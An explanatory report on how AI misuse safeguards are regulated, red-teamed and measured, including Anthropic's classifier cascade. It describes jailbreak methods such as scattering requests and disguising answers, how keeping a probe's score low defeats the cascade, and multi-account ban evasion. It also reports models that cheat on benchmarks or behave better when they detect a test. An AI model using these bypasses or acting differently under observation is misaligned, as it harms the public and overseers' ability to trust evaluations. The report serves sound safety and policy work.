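The **EU** has gone furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The voluntary General-purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a company signs it. Companies that sign commit to safeguards that can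 withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking and, in many cases, to outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from companies and, if that proves insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model for an evaluation, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. As of December 2026, it is unclear how often the AI Office will run its own tests rather than rely on companies' paperwork.

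The **US** position changed several times during 2026. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order covers models whose cyber capabilities cross a classified threshold, and it expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

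The order addresses what a model can do but does not cover testing whether its safeguards hold. A model with strong hacking abilities could cross the threshold even if its filters are excellent, and a less capable model might stay below it with no filters at all.

Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration finished the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under freedom-of-information law, but then declined to hand over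 key documents.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed another voluntary agreement. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had set a deadline for this promise, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An audit of whether a system works as intended could cover its misuse safeguards, but it could instead focus on agents that break into other companies' computers, which was the more immediate worry in September.

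Companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The government has other tools, such as the export-control order of June 2026, after which Anthropic made new commitments. Three bills before Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing programme and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues think that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

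Some states have rules of their own. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. It doesn't send in government testers. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead such testing through a stronger CAISI, because no state can fully match its expertise and resources.

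### Short tests and private results

The time available limits what any tester can find. AISI's collaboration with OpenAI ran for about three months and yielded a little over one report of a weakness per week. At that pace, a two-week test before a release would have found only two or three of the weaknesses. It could have found more if the easy ones came first, or fewer if the testers needed several weeks to learn the system. Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncover more complex problems than single evaluations do.

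A longer schedule would do less to fix testers' dependence on the companies. A company that expects to do badly can decline a voluntary test or offer only the public product. If it takes part, it still has some influence over what outsiders learn, because a government body that publishes an embarrassing result may not get the same access next time. The AI Security Institute says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. Both aims are useful, but testers can pursue them without telling customers which products failed.

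Publishing everything can help attackers. It can also make tests less useful, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being any safer. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for this reason. Confidentiality also lets companies share unfinished safeguards and known weaknesses, which they would probably withhold if every document could become public.

These reasons apply much more strongly to attack methods and test questions than to outcomes. A government could name the model and say how long the testers had, what access they got and whether the weaknesses remained after the retest, all without describing an attack. Anthropic's post discloses some information of this kind, naming broad classes of weakness after describing the repairs. A company might still object that a poor result would attract attackers to its product, which would be a reasonable concern if the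 weaknesses were still open. Waiting to publish until after the retest would remove much of that risk.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching the government's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism of the American cyber tests, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because their staff already work in secure facilities and the centres don't depend on money from the developers. Adding an assessor would take more time, which is a drawback when the government has a model for at most 30 days, but it would allow an outside check without making the work public.

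Legal powers like the EU's would stop companies from refusing a test, but they might not secure the help that made the 2025 tests productive. Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases, and OpenAI built special versions of its system for them. A company facing a fine might provide only the access the law requires and leave any further requests to its lawyers.

Common reporting rules would help under either arrangement. Two developers can currently both say truthfully that a government tested their safeguards, even if one opened its systems to testers for three months and the other gave them a week with the public product. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* lists comparability across companies as the first of its four principles.

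## How is resistance to attack measured?

Testers measure resistance to attack in at least five ways, each used to answer a different question. Readers would therefore struggle to compare developers' test results even if every developer published them in full.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate per attempt | How often does a single try get a harmful answer? |
| Attack success rate per request | For what share of harmful requests does at least one try work? |
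| Expert hours | How long does a skilled person take to find a universal jailbreak? |
| Money cost | How much does an attacker have to spend? |
| Bounty result | Did anyone who took part find a jailbreak for the prize on offer? |

The success rate per attempt is easy to confuse with the success rate per request, and the two can differ tenfold. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests 10 times each and get 50 harmful answers. The rate per attempt is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The rate per request is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. If each of the 50 answers came from a different request, that rate is 50%. If they all came from five requests that worked every time, it is 5%. The per-request rate can rise but never fall as testers add attempts, so it means little unless they report how many they made. Unless testers weight requests by severity, both rates count them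 equally, so a model that writes insults but refuses to discuss nerve agents can score the same as one that does the opposite.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak reflects a determined attacker's effort better than a success rate does, but it depends heavily on who is searching. In AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours, one expert worked on each model, and a different expert might have needed three hours or 20. Failed searches are even harder to interpret. If an expert gives up after 40 hours, the jailbreak would have taken that person more than 40 hours, but the result doesn't show how much more.

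Researchers can compare manual and automated attacks by how much they cost. FAR.AI, for example, reported that it broke two models' safeguards for under $300 each. For an automated attack, the expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At 10 cents an attempt and a 1 in 1,000 chance, that is $100. If the developer halves its prices, the cost falls to $50, although the safeguards are no weaker. A cost estimate may also leave out the work of inventing the attack.

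In a bounty, a company offers outsiders a prize for a working jailbreak. This can bring in many more people and ideas than a small red team, and a successful entry proves that a jailbreak exists. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that none exists, because specialists may not have tried. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $20,000 would make $1,000 on average, which might not pay a specialist for a week's work, while a criminal may value the harmful answer far more than that.

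Red-teaming exercises vary widely in who takes part and for how long. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Engagements ran from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Some organisers offered fixed pay or prize money, while others appealed to a wish to contribute to AI safety. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI separates claims that compare models from claims about the robustness of one safeguard, because a comparison needs equivalent conditions for every model.

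### How testers grade an answer

All five measures depend on a judge, the person or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Testers use four main judging methods, sometimes in combination.

The simplest measure is a refusal check, which counts an attack as successful whenever the model does not refuse. It is easy to run, and it suits requests that a model should refuse however good its answer would be, such as those for sexual material involving children. For requests that need technical knowledge, it can count an attack as successful even when the model's answer is nonsense.

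With a rubric, the judge also scores the quality of the answer. One widely used rubric, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), comes from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The judge, an AI model, records whether the answer was a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it was, each from 1 to 5. The instructions tell the judge to give the higher score when it is unsure, so its mistakes tend to inflate the number of successful attacks. The judge is also told to note errors in the answer, but neither rating measures correctness.

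Testers can also compare the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards. If the unprotected model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and the jailbroken one answers 30%, the jailbreak has removed much of the ability the attacker wanted. This comparison works best on questions with known answers, so researchers sometimes use harmless questions in place of harmful ones. A 2025 study of this loss of ability, known as the "jailbreak tax", found that accuracy on mathematics could fall by as much as 92%. Such a test measures how much a jailbreak damages the model's general performance, but not whether a particular harmful answer is correct.

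Expert review is the most direct way to find out whether an answer would help someone cause harm, but it is slow and can be distressing. Feffer and colleagues had more than 20,000 answers to grade in their experiment, far too many to read, so they used an AI judge. Even the limited review they did themselves exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

### Convincing answers that do not work

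Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built StrongREJECT because they doubted the jailbreak success rates in other researchers' papers, which were often close to 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they compared existing grading methods with human judgments and found that the methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Part of the reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's refusal training also tended to make the model less capable, so an answer counted as a success could be useless. StrongREJECT's grades matched human judgments better than earlier methods' grades did.

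A convincing, specific answer can still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge, SEAV, that checks whether instructions would work. SEAV splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and checks that the steps are in a workable order. An AI model then scores how well someone could follow the whole procedure, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak.

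The researchers applied SEAV to multi-step answers that the makers of four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 answers from JailbreakBench (51%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (35%), 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22%) and none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. These samples are small, and sampling error alone could move the 51% figure by about 14 percentage points either way. Nobody independently established whether SEAV or the original labels were right where they disagreed.

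A second experiment used 154 answers from models that gave harmful-looking but deliberately inaccurate help instead of refusing. A perfect judge would have rejected nearly all of them. The StrongREJECT rubric accepted 95.5% and SEAV accepted 42.2%. When the researchers ran SEAV with a different AI model and search tool, it accepted 18.2%. They did not check each answer for accuracy, so a few may have been correct by accident.

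StrongREJECT did much better on 262 answers that people had labelled as clear successes or failures, matching the labels 92.0% of the time, against 91.6% for SEAV. SEAV's extra checks therefore seem to matter most when a model gives fluent but false instructions, which a person without specialist training might also accept. The checks cost about $200 per 1,000 answers. SEAV can also still pass instructions that are too vague to use, such as "drill a hole".

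Stricter grading also changes what the score measures. If a model complies with a request for help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong, SEAV counts the jailbreak as unsuccessful, even though the model's error prevented harm and its safeguards did not. A more capable model with identical safeguards might get the chemistry right. Developers therefore need both the refusal rate, which measures how often safeguards blocked requests, and the validity score, which measures how much practical help got through.

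### When the judge makes mistakes

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading result when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that an attack truly works on 1% of attempts, and that the judge catches 75% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts there are 100 real successes, of which the judge catches 75. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 failures. The measured rate is

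0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0273,

or about 2.7%, nearly three times the true rate. Of the 273 flagged answers, 198 are harmless, so nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.0273 − 0.02) ÷ (0.75 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But when successes are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With the same measured rate, the true rate would be about 0.3% if the false-alarm rate were 2.5%, and about 1.7% if it were 1.5%.

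Those error rates are hard to know because attacks change the text that the judge has to grade, and can produce garbled answers unlike the harmful text that judges learned to recognise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, in tests that allowed for such changes. The judge in the example above is much more accurate and would be right 86.5% of the time on an equal mix of successes and failures.

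Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. Suppose testers count a request as broken if the judge flags any of 100 attempts. Against a model that never gives a harmful answer, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would still report success on

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

of requests, if its errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower the figure. But the problem does occur in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request, owed a disproportionate share of its apparent success to judges' false alarms.

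In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the StrongREJECT judge's scores on 262 labelled answers imply that it caught every successful attack but wrongly counted about 14% of failed attacks as successes. With those error rates, a model with a true attack success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 15%. The inflation would probably be smaller for a well-protected model, because most failed attacks would end in plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

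Testers can remove many false alarms by reading the flagged answers, which in the first example means reading 273 answers instead of 10,000. This would not find the 25 successful attacks that the judge missed, so testers also need to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts, grade them all correctly, and find no successes. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

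Although no attack succeeded in testing, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers would very probably succeed at least once.

The upper limit on the true success rate is higher if the judge misses some successful attacks. If the judge catches only 75% of them, 1,000 attempts with none flagged give a limit of about 0.4%. The limit also rises if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the testers had 10 ideas and worded each one 100 ways. If all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only 10 independent attempts, and the limit is about 26%.

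These limits apply only to the kinds of attack the testers sampled. Tests that use single messages in English reveal little about long conversations or other languages, however many messages the testers send. An adaptive attacker will also look for methods the testers did not try, and no confidence interval covers those. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in the alignment section of Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

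### How instructions change the findings

The kinds of attack that red-teamers try depend partly on their instructions. Feffer and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment published in November 2026. They took five real sets of instructions from exercises run by industry and academic organisations, and had an AI model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. Another copy of the same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version against each of five open-weight models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

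| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad harm / narrower harm / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Examples may have helped because they gave the attacker a pattern to imitate. The effect of naming a specific harm depended on the model and the subject. Against GLM-5.2, attacks written from instructions about physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time. When the instructions named a narrower or more specific physical harm, the rate fell to about 5%, apparently because the attacks triggered the model's refusals. A tester who used only the specific instructions would have judged GLM-5.2 much safer than one who used only the broad instructions.

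The kind of harm sought affected an attack's odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. The researchers estimated that changing the kind of harm typically shifted those odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. Both effects are modest, and all the factors in their statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

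The attackers were AI models, so the experiment does not show that people would respond the same way. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a stronger proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target. The results for detail and kind of harm are the best supported, because the researchers varied those deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between the five sets could explain part of their effect. A single AI judge graded all the answers, and its mistakes may have varied with the type of attack.

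An attack success rate of 14% in one report and 22% in another does not show that the second model is weaker, because a gap of that size could come from differences in the instructions given to red-teamers. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot be interpreted without those instructions. That seems right for comparisons, though a working jailbreak is still a weakness whatever the red-teamer was asked to find. Where publishing the full instructions would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing features such as length, the harms named and the time allowed.

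### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI reports giving its o3 model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, at different points in training. The share of answers in which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI has again seen models reason more about grading and oversight over the course of more recent training runs.

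Developers can count only the cases in which a model writes down its thoughts about grading and oversight. In one test, o3 did this in 54.9% of samples late in training, compared with 2.7% for the released model. Its rate of bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing about oversight.

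Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acted as agents in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. The change went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

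The forum writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, in which a single sentence told the Claude model Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the drop may have come more from that hint than from telling the model it was being tested.

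None of these experiments measured jailbreaks, and test recognition could raise or lower jailbreak scores. A model that recognises a safety test might refuse more than it would in real use, making the measured attack success rate too low, or it might treat the request as a harmless exercise and comply, making the rate too high. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both test recognition and external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real use.

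A model's ability to recognize tests casts more doubt on clean results than on successful attacks. If a red-teamer gets correct instructions for a weapon from the public product, they are dangerous whether or not the model detected a test. But if a model refuses 1,000 requests because they look like a test, the 0.3% limit applies only to its behavior in tests. Another 10,000 attempts of the same kind would tighten the limit without making it more relevant to real use.

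OpenAI has started tracking the gap between its agents' behaviour in safety tests and in real use. Doing the same for jailbreaks would be harder, because the successful attacks that a developer most needs to count are those its monitoring misses.

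## How well do filters around a model work, and what do they cost?

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what the filters should block and allow. Language models write many example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate more examples without waiting for real attacks.

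*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with Anthropic's 2025 filter system and how the company replaced it. The 2025 version used one filter to check the user's message and another to check the model's reply as it appeared. It showed promising early results against universal jailbreaks during thousands of hours of red-teaming. But it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of the traffic in Anthropic's products, which was too much for wide use. The researchers all work at Anthropic, so the company was evaluating its own system, although it paid outsiders to do much of the attacking.

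### What the 2025 filters missed

Two kinds of attack got past the 2025 design in further testing. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input filter didn't detect it. In the other, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer. The output filter checked only the answer, and some disguised answers make no sense without the question.

Both methods make the model worse at its task, though by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the GPQA science questions correctly, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's ability above chance, and the second removed about half. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find other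 disguises that reduce performance even less.

### Checking the question and answer together

Anthropic's main fix was an exchange classifier. It checks the user's message first, then keeps checking the message and reply together as the main model writes. An answer about "food flavourings" looks innocent without the request that gave the phrase its meaning. A harmful request split into scattered pieces is also easier to spot once the model starts putting them back together.

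This filter took 50% more compute to run than the 2025 pair because a larger model now had to check the output. Anthropic reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a light filter checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If the light filter uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the strong one uses 3, running the strong filter on 100 conversations takes 300 units. Having the light filter check all 100 and pass on 10 takes 100 + 30 = 130 units. Those proportions are close to the ones in Anthropic's system. The light filter can flag conversations more readily because a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

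The final version replaces the light filter with a linear probe, which reuses the main model's own activations. At each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. A higher z means the text is more likely to be harmful. The main model has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model used as an illustration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

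A simple probe did poorly at first, but two changes to its training helped. Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. It also made the training focus on the points where the probe gave the highest scores for harm. Because the labels apply to whole conversations, training without this second change would push the probe to give high scores even to the harmless opening of a conversation that ends badly.

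When the probe's score passes a threshold, the stronger filter checks the conversation as well, and the system combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(filter)

Combining the probe with a separate filter works better than using either alone. On a set of past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate filter's than two separate filters' scores were with each other, and this independence makes the extra layer useful. The cascade loses some of this benefit because the stronger filter never checks a conversation that the probe scores as safe. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low therefore gets past the whole system.

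### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic offered outsiders prizes of up to $25,000, later $35,000, for universal jailbreaks. Participants had to find a method that produced detailed answers to eight target questions about weapons. An AI judge graded each answer against a rubric built from an unprotected model's answers. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half of that model's score. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

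| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Product traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

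Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack that succeeded on all eight questions. Four attacks had succeeded on all eight against the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours of work. One had done so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The final system clearly costs less to run. Anthropic advertises a 40-fold reduction in computing costs relative to its own expensive exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the 2025 design. If the rebuilt 2025 design added 23% to computing costs, as the original did, the final system would add less than 1%.

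The gain in robustness is likely but less certain, because the counts are so small that luck could explain it. The two campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities between them. If the final system were exactly as weak as the 2025 design, and those vulnerabilities were spread at random across all the queries, the final system would have had one or none about 15% of the time.

The campaigns also differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the number of vulnerabilities reported. For the two later systems, Anthropic raised the top prize and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. It also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. Half of the target questions changed, and so did the model behind the filters. Anthropic thinks the change of model matters little,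 because earlier work found that the filters account for most of the system's resistance.

The definition of a high-risk vulnerability also excludes an attack that gets perfect answers to five of the eight questions, so the table would omit it. Someone who wants a particular weapon might need only one of those answers.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but if every hour were equally effective, that result would still be compatible (at 95% confidence) with one turning up about every 580 hours. Testing can also miss universal jailbreaks, as happened with the two-stage cascade. Nobody in its bounty programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

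### The price of false refusals

The final system's refusal rate comes from a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The 0.05% includes requests the filter would have been right to refuse, so the rate of false refusals is a little lower.

At 10 million legitimate requests a day, a false-refusal rate of 0.1% would block 10,000 of them, and a rate of 0.05% would block 5,000. The original 2025 system's rate of 0.38% would block 38,000.

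Nearly all the requests that a filter blocks may be legitimate, even if the filter is very good. Suppose 100 dangerous requests arrive each day among 10 million legitimate ones, and the filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 5,000 legitimate requests. Only about 2% of the blocked requests would be dangerous, so a developer can't treat a single block as evidence that the user meant harm.

False refusals also fall unevenly across topics. A weapons filter will almost never block a request for a pasta recipe. If 1% of the 10 million requests concern biology and all 5,000 false refusals are among them, the filter wrongly blocks 5% of biology requests, though only 0.05% of requests overall. A biologist who sends 20 requests a day would have about one blocked daily. These figures are illustrative, but the unevenness is real. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific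 requests more often than the separate filters did.

In the table above, moving from the two-stage cascade to the final system cut computing costs eightfold but raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. At 10 million requests a day, that is 1,400 more refusals daily. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for a much cheaper system that also seems more robust, though a biologist might have preferred fewer refusals.

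### How OpenAI's layers compare

Like Anthropic, OpenAI runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. The Astra system card describes OpenAI's first check as sorting by subject, while Anthropic's screens for signs of an attempt to get harmful help. Sorting by subject is easier, since the first check only has to recognise biology and the second can handle the hard judgements. However, every harmless biology question must then go through the second check too. An attacker can try to defeat either kind of first check by disguise, in OpenAI's case by making a biology question look as if it belongs to another subject.

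OpenAI has not put its filters through a public test with the same questions and prizes as Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell which are stronger. Some independent evidence suggests that one layer of OpenAI's safeguards can make up for weaknesses in another. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With OpenAI's biology filters off, an early version rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark. Earlier models had refused such requests without filters, so the refusal training had got worse between releases. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout.

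SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, and a week later received an updated model that refused every request even with the filters off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The filters would have hidden the problem from a tester with access only to the finished product. But the result covers one benchmark, and refusing a benchmark's requests is much easier than resisting someone who has spent 30 hours on a jailbreak.

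False refusals depend on the main model as well as the filters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Weaker models and trusted users

Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. This is safe only if the weaker model is harmless in that role. As weaker models improve, a fallback that was once harmless may no longer be, and the developer then has to protect it as carefully as the main model.

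Routing also raises the question of whether to tell the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026, after criticism that it was quietly downgrading some requests to Fable 5. The company had imposed the restrictions partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own AI, and it told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. The critics had a point, because a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may take a poor answer for the best the model can do and build on it. Silence does help security in one way, because an attacker learns less from a reply that looks normal than from a notice that the filter has fired. But I expect a determined attacker would notice the drop in quality fairly soon, while an ordinary user might not.

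Developers can also address the same problem through trusted access, which involves checking who the user is. A user's employer and past work may show whether a request is legitimate when its wording doesn't. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first, then widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for the company's life sciences model.

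This could remove most of the false refusals. In the example above, the filter wrongly blocked 5,000 biology requests a day. If vetted users sent 80% of those, and a looser filter for those users wrongly blocked only a tenth as many, false refusals would fall to 1,400 a day. The extra risk might be modest, because vetting is most likely to keep out novices, who have the most to gain.

The 1,000 remaining refusals among unvetted users would affect people who are hard to vet, such as students, independent security researchers, and scientists at small institutions unknown to the developer. Vetted accounts also become more valuable to steal. Vetting doesn't stop a trusted employee who turns malicious, which is a real worry in biology because such a person already has the laboratory skills that a novice lacks.

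### Attacks that need many attempts

Automated attacks such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking can defeat filters of this kind. The developers reply that such attacks need many attempts, and that monitoring and account bans should stop the attacker first.

The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's final system had permission to do so, and sent about 114 queries an hour. On the public product, an account that set off the filters at close to that rate would stand out. Suppose an automated attack triggers 100,000 flags before it succeeds, and the developer closes each account after 50 flags. The attacker would need 2,000 accounts, which would cost money and leave traces.

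But the developer can't set the limit too low without banning legitimate users. The biologist who loses one legitimate request a day would reach 50 flags in under two months. A stricter limit would stop more attackers but also ban more biologists, unless human reviewers or a vetting scheme can separate the two. False refusals therefore limit how well bans can work, and reducing them improves security somewhat as well as customer satisfaction.

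Bans also work mainly while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that gets past the filters will trigger few flags when someone uses it from a new account. The defence then depends on slower methods, such as finding the jailbreak in circulation and fixing it. An attacker can also search on a similar filter that nobody is monitoring, although an attack found that way may not work on the original.

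### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing the development of AI, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

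Some news reports confused the release pause with another delay described in the same essay. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That delay should end around January. The release pause depends on the filters getting better, so it could end sooner or last much longer.

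Amodei's wording makes the standard depend on what the model can do. A filter that an expert can beat in 100 hours may be good enough for a model that adds little to a textbook, but far too weak for one that could guide a novice through a whole project. The pause therefore means that Anthropic, which has published so much evidence for its filters, does not think they are ready for its next models. It is not an admission that the filters on its existing products have failed. In January its researchers called the new classifiers "production-grade", which they were for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the standard changed in less than a year.

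Anthropic's statement that its safeguards fall short is more believable than a claim of success would be, because companies seldom volunteer such failings and holding back a finished model costs revenue. But Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. Anthropic has also made expensive staffing changes that it would be unlikely to make for show. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

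Amodei gave no failure rate in the passage and did not say what kind of misuse worried him. "Misuse classifiers" could include filters against hacking as well as weapons. The January results cover only weapons questions, so the pause doesn't contradict them. Anthropic may never have published a comparable test of the filters that fell short.

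## How much does protection differ between companies and kinds of harm?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests are too different to compare, but in July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the models withstood every attack, while dozens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on the other two.

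### One set of attacks, four models

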